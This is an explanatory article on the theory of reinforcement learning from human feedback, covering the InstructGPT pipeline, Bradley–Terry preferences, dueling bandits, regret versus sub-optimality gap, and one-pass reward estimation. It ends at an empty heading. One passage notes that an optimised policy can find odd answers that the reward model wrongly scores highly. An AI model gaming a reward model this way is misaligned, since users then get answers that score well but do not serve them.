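# Training and deployment as separate learning problems in reinforcement learning from human feedback

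## How RLHF learns from comparisons, before and after release

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A person compares two answers to the same request and picks the better one. A developer uses many such choices to fit a second model that scores answers by how well they match people's preferences, then adjusts the language model so that its answers score well. The method suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula. For example, most people can say which of two answers is more tactful, even though hardly anyone could define a tactful answer exactly. Researchers first applied it to simulated robots and Atari games, and it became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of 2022.

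In the training stage, before release, the developer gets comparisons from paid annotators or a stored dataset. In the deployment stage, after release, users may make comparisons while using the model. Theorists describe both stages with the same few assumptions about how preferences arise.

### The standard pipeline

A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how two models continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base gave the right name, then went on to state governors, gambling law and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gave the name and the dates of the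 two terms, then stopped.

Post-training is everything between pretraining and release. It now includes imitation of example answers, learning from preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result. RLHF is a way of learning from preferences. It attracted most of the interest in post-training in early 2023 but is now one component among several.

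OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, set the recipe that Lambert still treats as canonical. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) first had contractors write good answers to prompts, then fine-tuned the pretrained model GPT-3 on about 13,000 training prompts with such answers. Fine-tuning on such demonstrations produces the reference policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule that maps a situation to an action. Here the language model is the policy, a prompt is the situation and a whole answer is the action.

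Ouyang and colleagues next collected comparisons. They assembled 33,000 prompts, some written by the contractors and the rest by customers trying out earlier models on OpenAI's test page. For each prompt they sampled between four and nine answers, mostly from the fine-tuned model, and a contractor ranked them. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The pairs from one prompt are far from independent. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so they processed each prompt's pairs together. The roughly 40 contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

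A reward model turns these choices into a score, which is a fairly rough stand-in for human preference. Ouyang and colleagues took a fine-tuned language model, removed the final layer that produces next-token predictions, and trained the rest to output a single number for a prompt and an answer. In cross-validation, their reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labellers with 69.6%. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) gave 60–75% as the usual maximum accuracy at that time.

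In the last step, policy optimisation, the language model answers further prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT) without human labels. The reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the same-sized GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3.

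Developers can repeat the cycle by collecting comparisons on the improved model, refitting the reward model and optimising the model again. According to Lambert, the leading models go through many such rounds as of 2026.

### The contextual dueling bandit

In most reinforcement learning, an action changes the situation the learner faces next, as a chess move changes the board. In the standard form of RLHF, however, the answer to one prompt does not determine the next prompt, and the reward model gives one score to the whole answer rather than to each token. As Lambert and Calandra point out, this reduces the problem to a contextual bandit.

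The name comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A gambler in front of several machines pulls one lever at a time and sees only what that lever pays. The problem is contextual if some information arrives before each choice, and dueling if the learner picks two options and finds out only which one won. For a language model, a round of the contextual dueling bandit goes as follows:

1. A prompt x arrives.
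2. The learner puts forward two answers, a and b.
3. A person reports which one they prefer, recorded as y = 1 for a and y = 0 for b.

The learner sees only which of the answers it showed was preferred, with no score, no reason for the choice, and no information about other answers. *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses this model of feedback for both training and deployment, but who chooses the prompt and the answers varies. In a stored dataset, someone else has already chosen all of them, while a learner serving live users chooses the answers but not the prompt.

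Real conversations don't quite fit the model, because what a user asks next depends on what the assistant has just said. The usual remedy is to treat the whole conversation so far as the prompt, which keeps the mathematics simple but ignores how one answer affects the rest of the exchange.

### From preferences to rewards

The bandit specifies what the learner sees but not how the preference arises. Nearly all of the theory uses the Bradley–Terry model, which supposes that every answer has a hidden reward r(x,a) and that the chance of preferring one answer depends on the difference between the two rewards:

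P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal reward, people prefer each one half the time. A reward difference of 1 gives 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or 73%, so people still prefer the lower-reward answer about one time in four. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 5 gives more than 99%. Equivalently, the reward difference is the logarithm of the odds that a person prefers a.

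Adding 10 to every reward does not change the predicted preferences, because the formula uses only the differences between rewards. Comparisons therefore cannot determine an absolute level of quality. Ouyang and colleagues had to choose a zero point by hand, so they shifted their reward model to make the contractors' demonstrations score 0 on average.

The model treats disagreement as noise around a shared reward. Two labellers who each pick the better answer with probability p will agree with probability p² + (1−p)². With a reward difference of 1, they would agree only 61% of the time. If every pair of answers had the same reward difference and all the InstructGPT contractors had the same underlying preferences, their 73% agreement would correspond to a p of about 84% and a reward difference of about 1.6. Neither condition is likely to hold exactly, and we can't tell from the comparisons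 alone whether two people disagreed through carelessness or because they wanted different things.

Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards under which the recorded choices were most probable. For each comparison the training procedure computes a loss,

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)),

and lowers its average over the dataset. If the reward model puts the chosen answer ahead by 1, the loss is 0.31; if it puts the rejected answer ahead by 1, the loss is 1.31. The larger penalty pushes the two scores in the right direction.

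A single hidden reward also rules out cyclic preferences. If most people prefer a to b, and most prefer b to c, the Bradley–Terry model implies that most prefer a to c, but real groups of people may not follow this pattern. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore starts from a more general model, in which each pair of answers has its own preference probability, and treats Bradley–Terry as the special case in which a reward function generates all of those probabilities.

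### A reward linear in known features

A reward function over all possible prompts and answers could have any shape, and no finite set of comparisons would pin it down. Theorists commonly narrow the problem by assuming that the reward is linear:

r(x,a) = φ(x,a)·θ.

Here φ(x,a) is a list of numbers describing the prompt and answer, and θ is an equally long list of unknown weights. The dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. Li and colleagues take φ from the last layer of a language model, the internal state just before the model would turn it into a prediction. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one of the models in their experiments, the list has 4,096 entries, so learning human preferences means estimating 4,096 weights.

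The assumption matches how engineers usually build a reward model, with one linear layer on top of the language model's final internal state. All the complicated processing of language happens inside φ, and θ only weighs the features φ extracts. The assumption also simplifies the mathematics. If z is the difference φ(x,a) − φ(x,b), the Bradley–Terry probability becomes σ(z·θ). This is logistic regression, a standard statistical method for outcomes with two values, and statisticians know how to bound the error of its estimates. Each comparison gives information about θ only along the direction z, so comparing two answers with identical features gives no information about θ.

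This simplification assumes that φ is known and fixed, but engineers normally train the whole network on the comparisons, so the features change along with the weights. Li and colleagues also assume that some θ reproduces human preferences exactly, and they cap the size of both φ and θ. Those caps limit how strong a preference can be, which matters for the non-linearity coefficient κ, a measure of how little information near-certain preferences provide. Wu and colleagues don't assume linearity, which allows preference functions of more varied shapes, but they still assume that the true function belongs to a known, finite set of candidates.

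Assuming linearity is a reasonable simplification for theoretical work. A guarantee proved for the linear case applies to a reward model in which only the last layer is trained. For a fully trained network, it only suggests what should help.

### Keeping the policy near its starting point

With a reward in hand, the obvious goal would be to make it as high as possible. Developers do not do quite that, because the reward model is reliable only for answers resembling those that people have compared, and a policy free to roam will find odd answers to which the reward model mistakenly gives high scores. They add a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The KL-regularised objective is to choose the policy π that maximises

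E[r(x,a)] − β · E[KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))],

where prompts x come from the distribution of interest and answers a come from π. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference policy π_ref. It is the average, over answers that π produces, of log π(a|x) − log π_ref(a|x), and it is zero only when the two policies agree.

The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes the model for moving away from the reference policy, its starting point. The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(r(x,a)/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose there are only two possible answers, the reference policy gives each half the time, and their rewards differ by 1. The best policy then gives the better answer 52% of the time with β = 10, 73% with β = 1, and more than 99.9% with β =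 0.1. Wu and colleagues write the same coefficient as 1/η, so a large η in their formulas means a weak penalty.

Li and colleagues leave the penalty out of their measures of performance, so the optimal policy in their analysis always gives the single answer with the highest reward, whereas Wu and colleagues include the penalty, so their optimal policy always retains some randomness.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, optimises the same objective without a separate reward model or a reinforcement-learning step. It rearranges the formula for the best policy to express an answer's reward in terms of how much more probable the policy makes that answer than the reference policy does. Putting that expression into the Bradley–Terry formula lets the developer train the language model directly on the comparisons.

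### Who makes the comparisons

For the training stage, developers buy or download comparisons. Lambert describes a typical purchase, in which the developer and a data vendor agree on long written instructions and the vendor's workers deliver labelled pairs in weekly batches over about six weeks. His example of a smaller contract costs around $500,000. The early batches are mostly for calibration, and the team expects to throw away more of them than of later ones. Many developers use existing datasets instead. UltraFeedback, which Li and colleagues use in their experiments, covers about 64,000 prompts, and its judgements come from a language model rather than from people. Such synthetic labels are much cheaper, and the same mathematics applies to them, but the reward model then learns another model's preferences.

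Even human labels come from people judging on someone else's behalf. Most of the InstructGPT prompts came from customers, but contractors judged the answers. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that a contractor reading only the prompt might misjudge what its writer wanted.

During deployment, the person who writes the prompt also judges the answers. A chat application may show two answers side by side and ask which is better; Lambert reproduces a case in which ChatGPT offered him two with almost the same content. Arena, a public website for comparing models, also lets visitors declare a tie, which the two-valued y cannot represent. More often, the user sees one answer with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath it and can ignore both. Some companies train later models on these reactions, while others use them only to compare models.

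The theoretical version of deployment is simpler than this. In Li and colleagues' account, a user submits a prompt, the model returns two answers, the user picks the better one, and the learner updates its estimate of θ before the next prompt. Because every answer goes to someone who wanted help, theorists count the quality of each one during deployment, whereas for training they evaluate only the final policy.

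## Why training and deployment are judged by different measures

The choice between judging every answer and judging only the final policy also arises outside language models. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) illustrates the difference with two kinds of trial. When doctors test treatments for a severe disease, all the participants are ill, so a wrong treatment harms a patient even if the doctors learn from it. A cosmetics company can test several formulas for a cream before selling any, so only the formula it finally chooses matters. The training stage of RLHF resembles the cosmetics test, and learning from live users resembles the medical trial.

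### The gap and the regret

For the training stage, Li and colleagues use the sub-optimality gap:

SubOpt(π) = E[r(x,π*(x)) − r(x,π(x))].

Here π is the policy that training produces, π* gives each prompt its highest-reward answer, and the prompts x come from a fixed distribution ρ, which represents the requests the model will receive. The gap is the average reward lost per prompt. A model that gives the best answer to 90% of prompts and falls short by 0.5 on the rest has a gap of 0.05. The formula does not include the answers that annotators compared during training, so a developer may show them bad answers if that improves the final model. Bandit theorists usually call this quantity simple regret.

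For deployment, the measure is regret:

Reg_T = Σ [r(x_t,π*(x_t)) − (r(x_t,a_t) + r(x_t,b_t))/2], summed over the rounds t = 1 to T.

In round t, a user sends the prompt x_t and the model shows two answers, a_t and b_t. Regret is the total loss over T rounds. It keeps growing as long as the model makes mistakes, so theorists study how fast it grows. If it grows in proportion to T, the model is not improving. If it grows like √T, quadrupling the number of prompts only doubles the total loss, so the average loss per prompt halves.

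The second formula uses the prompts users actually sent, which need not follow any fixed distribution. Both formulas compare an answer with the best available answer to the same prompt, so a model incurs no loss if it gives the least bad answer to a prompt that has no good one.

### Why both answers count

The regret formula averages the loss over the two answers shown, which is one of two conventions that *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (2018) traces to the early literature. This convention, called strong regret, goes back to Yue and Joachims in 2009. Weak regret, which Yue and colleagues proposed in 2012, counts only the loss from the better option. Weak regret seems reasonable for tasks like restaurant recommendation, where a person can simply ignore the worse suggestion. But someone comparing two long chatbot answers has to read both, and under the Bradley–Terry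 model will sometimes choose the worse one.

For a chatbot, weak regret is also too easy to keep low. A learner can put its best answer so far in one slot and anything in the other. Once the first slot holds the truly best answer, weak regret is zero in every later round, even if the second slot holds gibberish. *Dueling Bandits With Weak Regret* (2017) describes an algorithm whose expected total weak regret stays below a constant however long it runs. In a simulation with 50 options, where the better option won 80% of comparisons, the algorithm found the best option after about 500 comparisons.

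Ji and colleagues proposed a similar measure for RLHF in 2024 that counted the loss on only one chosen answer. Li and colleagues objected that the learner could then use the other answer purely for exploration. They instead averaged the loss over both answers, because a good user experience needs both to be good enough.

Under the averaged version, if a prompt has a single best answer, the learner can avoid regret only by showing that answer twice. It learns nothing from comparing an answer with itself, so every informative comparison during deployment adds some regret.

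### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, with rewards 1.0 and 0.8. The difference of 0.2 means people prefer the better answer with probability σ(0.2), or 55%. A handful of comparisons can't distinguish this from an even split. After n comparisons, the 95% margin of error on the observed win rate is about 0.98/√n, so it takes about 390 comparisons to reduce the margin to the 5 points between 55% and 50%.

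Even then, the observed lead would fall short of the margin in about half of such runs. Detecting the difference four times out of five would take about 790 comparisons. Picking the answer with more wins requires less data, and after 390 comparisons the pick is wrong only about 2.4% of the time.

In training, the 390 comparisons require 390 labels. If the developer then picks the right answer, the gap on this prompt is zero, regardless of which answers the annotators had to read. In deployment, each comparison also gives a user two answers with an average reward of 0.9, which is 0.1 below the best. Over 390 rounds, that adds up to 39 units of regret. Weak regret would be zero, because the better answer appears in every pair.

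The 39 units are a loss relative to a model that gave the better answer from the start. A model that picked one of the two answers at random and never collected feedback would lose the same 0.1 per prompt on average, for as long as it was used.

As the answers get closer in reward, the number of paid labels needed grows faster than the users' total regret. With rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, the better answer wins only 52.5% of the time, and the developer needs about 1,540 comparisons. Halving the difference has roughly quadrupled the number of labels, but each comparison now adds only 0.05 units of regret, so the total only doubles, to about 77 units.

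### Who chooses the prompt and the answers

The stages also differ in what the learner controls. The framework of Li and colleagues, which they published in February 2025 and revised under a new title for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference later that year, divides RLHF as follows:

| Setting | Who chooses the prompt | Who chooses the two answers | What the measure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive training | Whoever compiled the dataset | Whoever compiled the dataset | The final policy (sub-optimality gap) |
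| Active training | The learner | The learner | The final policy (sub-optimality gap) |
| Deployment | The user | The learner | Both answers in every round (regret) |

Each setting needs its own algorithm. A learner with a stored dataset can only decide how much to trust the data, an active learner can choose the most informative comparisons, and a learner serving users has to balance gathering information against showing them good answers. Some methods don't fit any one setting exactly. In the iterative method that Xiong and colleagues studied in 2024, the developer picks prompts at random from a pool and the current model generates the answers.

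Letting the learner choose its prompts makes sense only in training. If a learner judged by regret could do this, it could pick a question about the capital of France, show the correct answer twice, and repeat this forever. It would learn nothing about harder requests, yet its regret would be zero in every round, because regret compares each answer only with the best answer to the same prompt. The learner could not minimize the sub-optimality gap this way, because the final policy is evaluated on prompts from ρ, regardless of which prompts the learner studied.

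*Active Learning for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits* (Brunskill, Karmarkar and Li, 2026) also lets the learner choose contexts while it explores and has the environment supply them once the policy is in use. In the paper's example with 50 features, one common context arrives about 98% of the time, and each of 49 rare ones arrives about once in 2,500 rounds. A learner that waits for contexts to arrive spends nearly all its effort on the common one, even though it soon has nothing left to learn there. Choosing the rare contexts instead reduces the bound on the learner's gap by a factor of √50, or about 7. In the worst case, choosing contexts does not improve the rate. On real data about doses of the blood thinner warfarin, the paper's method often needed 5,000 fewer samples than rival methods to learn an equally good policy.

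A live service keeps a little of this freedom because it can choose which of its users' prompts to request comparisons for. Ji and colleagues studied learners designed to request few comparisons. But the service has to answer every prompt, and the losses on all of them count.

### Whether one method can serve both aims

Up to a point, a learner with low regret will also end up with a good final policy. After n rounds, it can pick one round at random and recommend what it did in that round. Bubeck and colleagues observe that the expected loss of this recommendation equals the expected regret divided by n. With prompts, this also works if the prompts in those rounds came from the distribution on which the final policy will be tested.

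In the worst case, this is about as well as any learner can do. *Instance-optimal PAC Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Li, Ratliff and colleagues, 2022) points to an existing algorithm that achieves the best worst-case rate for regret and also finds a good policy with no more samples than the worst-case optimum. The guarantees in the RLHF framework fit this pattern. The regret bound for deployment grows like √T, and the gap bound for active training is the same expression divided by T, so it shrinks like 1/√T.

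The aims conflict when a problem is easier than the worst case and a method tries to take full advantage of that.

Bubeck and colleagues proved this for a bandit without prompts, in which each of a few options pays 1 with some fixed, unknown probability and otherwise pays 0. The lowest achievable regret grows like log n, and a method that achieves it tries each inferior option only about log n times. The best final recommendation needs far more evidence about inferior options. If the learner tries every option equally often, its chance of recommending the wrong one shrinks exponentially in n. Their theorem covers any method that keeps its expected regret below a constant multiple of some function ε(n) on every problem of this kind. The expected simple regret of such a method is then at least

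(Δ/2) · e^(−D·ε(n)),

where Δ is the difference between the best option and the next best, and D does not depend on n. If ε(n) is log n, the bound becomes (Δ/2)·n^(−D), so the simple regret falls no faster than a power of n. The result requires at least three options, all with different chances of paying and none certain to pay. It also holds only for some ordering of the options, because a method that always recommends the first one will sometimes be right by luck.

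The proof uses the case where the best option, by bad luck, gives no reward the first few times it is tried. The learner can't yet distinguish it from an option that never gives a reward, and a learner that guarantees low regret has to stop trying such options after about log n tries. For an option that gives a reward half the time, the chance of ten failures in a row is about one in a thousand, while the chance of a hundred is about one in 10³⁰. Stopping early therefore risks a mistake that the learner would almost never make after more tries. If the worst option has also given no reward so far, the learner has no evidence to tell the best from the worst, and under some ordering of the options it will recommend the wrong one.

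This result applies to long runs. Bubeck and colleagues found, in theory and in simulations, that methods designed for low regret can give better final recommendations when n is small or moderate. A developer with a limited labelling budget might therefore do well with a low-regret method, even when only the final recommendation matters.

With prompts, the conflict already appears in the number of rounds the learner needs. In their 2022 paper, Li and colleagues constructed a problem with m equally likely contexts, two actions in each, and m candidate policies. Every wrong policy differs from the right one in only two contexts, so to rule them all out the learner has to try the bad action in nearly every context, which takes at least about m bad choices. A learner free to explore can finish in about m·log m rounds. A learner that must keep its regret over T rounds near √T can't make m bad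 choices until T is close to m², and the formal lower bound is of order m²/log m. With a thousand contexts, ignoring constants, the first learner needs about 6,900 rounds and the second about 145,000. The comparison assumes that the learner must identify the exact best policy with at least a set probability (90% in their illustration), and that its regret stays within the worst-case optimum on every problem and for every length of run.

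A developer may not need the exact best policy, however, and would settle for a small gap. For that case, *Proportional Response* (Krishnamurthy, Athey and colleagues, 2023) proves a lower bound on regret. The bound covers problems with K actions and rewards between 0 and 1, in which the best action in every context beats all the others by at least 0.24. Suppose a method guarantees, with at least 95% confidence on every such problem, a gap smaller than the worst-case optimum by a factor of √ω, where ω can be at most K. Then, for a suitably constructed set of contexts and reward functions, its expected regret on some problem exceeds the worst-case optimum by a factor of at least about √ω, ignoring logarithmic terms. With ω = 4, halving the gap means doubling the regret. The paper's algorithm lets the user set ω and comes close to this trade-off when T is large. At ω = 1, it keeps nearly optimal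 worst-case rates for both measures, in line with the earlier results.

Without contexts, a simple method called successive elimination beats the worst-case rates on both measures by permanently dropping each action once the data rule it out, though Bubeck and colleagues showed that it can't reach the fastest possible rate on both. Contexts make dropping actions riskier. Krishnamurthy and colleagues compute sets of plausible actions that contain the best action in most contexts but may miss it in some, so a learner meant to find the best final policy has to keep trying actions that look bad.

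In all three proofs, the learner takes one action per round and receives a numerical reward. None covers comparisons, so they don't strictly apply to RLHF. I still expect a similar conflict there, because a learner can only rule out bad answers by showing them, and the averaged regret includes the loss from each one shown.

### When deployment is also data collection

Training and deployment are most clearly separate when a system gets no feedback on the choices that matter. Deshmukh, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Simple Regret Minimization for Contextual Bandits*, describe small satellites that carry several magnetic sensors and must choose which one to rely on at each moment. In some parts of the orbit, such as near another spacecraft, the true magnetic field is already known. The satellite can check its choice there, and a poor choice does no harm because nobody needs the estimate.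 Elsewhere, every choice matters, but the satellite gets no feedback. It therefore makes sense to judge the system only on the choices it makes without feedback.

A chatbot that learns from its users gets feedback in the same round in which its mistakes do harm, so theorists use regret to judge it. In other cases, learning and deployment alternate. The satellite moves in and out of the regions where it can learn. Language-model developers release a model, gather reactions, retrain and release again, so each deployment also collects data for the next model. Deshmukh and colleagues analyse a single switch from learning to deployment for simplicity, though their algorithm can switch back and forth indefinitely.

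Regret over a single deployment does not measure the value of the data left at the end. In the worked example, suppose the next model will answer a million similar prompts with whichever answer won more comparisons. After 390 comparisons, the choice is wrong about 2.4% of the time, and a wrong choice loses 0.2 units per prompt, so the expected future loss is about 4,800 units. Another 400 comparisons would add 40 units of regret for current users and reduce the expected future loss to about 490. A developer who looked only at the current deployment would have no reason to run these extra comparisons near its end.

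One could instead treat the series of releases as a single problem and add up the losses from every round, weighting each by 0 if a paid annotator reads the answers and by 1 if a user does. Training and deployment would then be the two ends of a scale, and volunteers who test an early version might fall between them. The algorithm of Krishnamurthy and colleagues suits this approach because a developer can set ω according to how much the next model matters compared with the current users.

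Choosing the weights is difficult because the developer has to guess how many people the next model will serve and whether they will ask similar things. No choice of weights would give the learner control over what users ask. A developer can pay annotators to compare answers about a rare disease today, but a deployed model can get feedback on such answers only after a user asks about the disease.

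## Estimating the reward and its uncertainty

A learner that serves live users and one that works from a stored dataset must both first estimate the reward weights θ from comparisons and work out how wrong that estimate could be. The learner with a stored dataset then avoids answers whose reward is uncertain (pessimism), while one that chooses its own comparisons seeks them out.

### Maximum likelihood and the confidence set

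The standard estimate, maximum likelihood, minimises the usual reward-model loss summed over all the comparisons. For comparison i, with feature difference z_i, that loss is

ℓ_i(θ) = −y_i log σ(z_i·θ) − (1 − y_i) log(1 − σ(z_i·θ)).

Its gradient is (σ(z_i·θ) − y_i)z_i, the error in the predicted probability times the feature difference. No formula gives the minimum directly, so an algorithm has to approach it in steps.

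The accuracy of the estimate depends on which feature differences the data contain. Theorists summarize these in a matrix, V = Σ z_i z_iᵀ, usually with a multiple of the identity matrix added so that V has an inverse. Suppose there are two features. In 100 comparisons the answers differ by 1 in the first feature only, and in 4 comparisons they differ by 1 in the second only. Without the added multiple of the identity, V has 100 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

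The confidence set contains every θ close enough to the estimate θ̂, with distance measured through V:

‖θ − θ̂‖_V ≤ β, where ‖u‖_V = √(uᵀVu).

The radius β is large enough for the set to contain the true θ with probability at least 1 − δ. The set is an ellipsoid, narrow in directions with plenty of data. In the example, it is five times as long along the second feature as along the first.

For a new pair of answers with feature difference z, the width is √(zᵀV⁻¹z). A pair that differs by 1 in only the first feature has a width of 0.1, and a pair that differs by 1 in only the second has a width of 0.5. If the true θ lies in the confidence set, the true reward difference differs from the estimate by at most β times the width. The reward difference for a pair can therefore be very uncertain even when the dataset is large, if few comparisons in the dataset involved similar feature differences.

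Maximum likelihood needs more computation per update as comparisons accumulate. Each optimisation step goes through all t comparisons collected so far, and the algorithm needs about log t steps to reduce the optimisation error to 1/t, which is small enough to ignore. Round t therefore takes time of order t log t and storage of order t. Ignoring constants, updating after the 30,000th comparison would require about 310,000 gradient evaluations. This matters for a system that updates after every answer from a user, but hardly affects a developer who fits the reward model once, after collecting all the data.

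### The non-linearity coefficient

V gives every comparison the same weight, but some comparisons are much more informative than others. If people prefer one answer 99% of the time, we learn little about how much better it is from seeing it win again. The slope of the logistic function, σ′(w) = σ(w)(1 − σ(w)), measures the information in a comparison with reward difference w. It is 0.25 when the answers are equally good and approaches zero as the preference becomes certain.

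The non-linearity coefficient κ is the largest value of

1/σ′(w) = 2 + e^w + e^(−w)

over all the reward differences that the caps on φ and θ allow. If all answers were equally good, κ would be 4. A largest difference of 1 gives 5.1, and a largest difference of 5 gives about 150.

Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) measured κ at 172 ± 85 while training a reward model, as reported in *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling*, the revised version of their paper on the two stages. A value of 172 corresponds to a reward difference of about 5.1, or a 99.4% preference. κ is defined as a fixed maximum, so a figure that varies this much presumably reflects the weights and comparisons in use at the time. Because κ grows exponentially with the reward difference, the range from 86 to 257 corresponds only to differences between 4.4 and 5.5.

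A developer needs about 16 comparisons of the same pair of answers to estimate a reward difference of zero with a standard error of 0.5. A difference of 5.1 requires about 690 comparisons for the same standard error, because the worse answer wins only about four of them, and those few wins provide most of the information about the size of the difference.

Early analyses allowed for this by treating every comparison as if it were as uninformative as the worst one. This is safe but wastes information. Suppose a hundred comparisons share the same feature difference, of length 1, and each has a reward difference of 1. Together they contribute 100 × 0.197, or about 20, units of information in the direction of that feature difference. The worst-case treatment with κ = 172 would count them as less than 0.6 units.

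### From stored data to a single pass

Faury, Abeille and colleagues (2022), in *Jointly Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*, found a way to use the slope of each comparison without refitting on all the old data. They observed that the sum of many past losses curves upwards around its minimum like a bowl, so a quadratic function approximates it well. To describe a quadratic, the learner needs only its centre and a matrix. A single loss has flat tails that no quadratic can match, so they kept the newest loss exact and compressed the rest:

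θ_{t+1} = the θ that minimises ℓ_t(θ) + (1/2η)‖θ − θ_t‖²_{H_t}, with

H_t = λI + Σ_{i<t} σ′(z_i·θ_{i+1}) z_i z_iᵀ.

The first term moves θ to fit the newest comparison. The second keeps θ near the old estimate, most strongly in directions where H_t is large. Unlike V, the matrix H_t weights each past comparison by its slope, computed just after the learner has used that comparison. Theorists call this distance measure a local norm. The number λ sets the size of H_t before any data arrive, and η is a step size.

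This is an implicit update, because the new estimate depends on the gradient at that same estimate. The learner has to find it by iteration, in about log t steps per round. The computation per round no longer grows in proportion to the size of the dataset, but it still grows slowly.

Li and colleagues wanted a constant cost, which requires a formula for the answer. The simplest way to get one is to replace ℓ_t by its tangent at θ_t, as standard online mirror descent does. A tangent keeps falling at the same rate however far θ moves, though, while the real loss levels off once the model predicts the observed choice well. The learner therefore tends to move too far. Li and colleagues added the second-order term, which describes how the loss curves at θ_t, following earlier work on logistic bandits. Setting the derivative to zero then gives

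θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η(H_t + ησ′(z_t·θ_t) z_t z_tᵀ)⁻¹ g_t, where g_t = (σ(z_t·θ_t) − y_t)z_t.

If the result exceeds the cap on θ, the learner moves it to the nearest allowed point. It then adds σ′(z_t·θ_{t+1})z_t z_tᵀ to the matrix and can discard the comparison.

In an example with two features, let θ = (0,0), z = (1,0), y = 1 and λ = η = 1. The model predicts a 50% chance that the first answer wins, and it does win. The gradient is −0.5 in the first coordinate and the slope is 0.25, so the first weight moves by 0.5/(1 + 0.25) = 0.4. The slope at the new estimate is 0.24, so the first diagonal entry of the matrix grows from 1 to 1.24. The second weight stays at 0 and its matrix entry stays at 1, because the comparison gave no information about the second feature.

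If the same pair comes up again and the other answer wins, the first weight moves back to −0.004. Fitting both comparisons together by maximum likelihood, with any penalty that favours small weights, would give exactly 0. The one-pass estimate is slightly different because the learner processed the first comparison before the second arrived.

For the first comparison in this example, the exact loss, the second-order approximation and the tangent lead to the following new weights:

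| Matrix entry before the update | Exact loss | Second-order approximation | Tangent only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.401 | 0.400 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 1.63 | 1.43 | 5.00 |

With a lot of past information, the tangent and second-order approximations both agree closely with the exact answer. With little, a single choice moves the tangent estimate to a 99% preference, while the second-order estimate stays near the exact answer. The second-order approximation works poorly when the model is confidently wrong, because the slope there is close to zero and the extra term hardly limits the step. The proof requires λ to be large enough to keep such errors small.

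### What the gain of √κ means

For this estimator, Li and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the true θ satisfies

‖θ − θ_t‖_{H_t} ≤ β_t, with β_t of order √d·(log(t/δ))²,

in every round at once. The order of the radius does not involve κ. To compare this with older results, they convert it to the norm based on V. No slope is smaller than 1/κ, so H_t is at least V/κ in every direction, and the error measured through V is at most about √(κd). The earlier bound for maximum likelihood, from Zhu and colleagues in 2023, was about κ√d. The new bound is smaller by a factor of √κ, or about 13 when κ is 172.

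The error in these bounds shrinks as one over the square root of the number of comparisons, so a bound 13 times smaller guarantees the same accuracy with 172 times fewer comparisons. The conversion to V also assumes that every comparison is as uninformative as possible. If most comparisons are between answers of similar quality, H_t is much larger than V/κ, and the improvement could reach κ/2, or 86, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

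These factors compare the guarantees of two proofs, not measured savings in labels, and the older proof may have been loose. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) say in *Generalized Linear Bandits* that it was. They report that the original analysis of maximum likelihood made the regret bound proportional to κ, but that three papers from 2024 used a finer analysis to show that the estimation error of maximum likelihood does not depend on κ either. So the one-pass method's advantage over maximum likelihood is that it is equally accurate with less computation.

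The experiments fit this reading. Zhang and colleagues simulated logistic bandits with κ at 21, 137 and 963; the middle setting is close to the value measured for the language model. A method based on maximum likelihood had the lowest regret but needed the most computation, while their one-pass method had slightly more regret and ran much faster. Li and colleagues trained reward models on 6,400 randomly chosen comparisons. Maximum likelihood reached 69.5% accuracy in 4,876 seconds, and the one-pass method reached 69.0% in 1,456 seconds. The difference in accuracy is about as large as the variation between runs.

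A speed-up of about three is far less than comparing t log t with a constant would suggest. The theoretical estimate assumes that maximum likelihood is solved almost exactly in every round, which nobody does with a large network. Both methods also have to run the language model on each new answer.

In another test, on 30,000 comparisons, Li and colleagues found that their method learned faster than one using plain stochastic gradient descent, especially over the first 10,000. The gap narrowed when they combined each method with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts its steps using past gradients. They suggest that Adam already supplies some of the second-order information. Since developers commonly train with Adam or a close relative, the smaller gap better indicates what they would gain.

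Even with the better confidence set, a factor of √κ remains in the later guarantees for active training and deployment. Li and colleagues think this factor is unavoidable in RLHF because the loss is a difference in hidden reward, which a flat logistic curve makes harder to detect but no smaller. The best results for logistic bandits have removed κ from the main term, but in those problems the learner's reward is the probability of success itself, such as the chance of a click. Where the curve is flat, two options are hard to tell apart, but choosing the wrong one loses little reward.

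### Constants in theory and in practice

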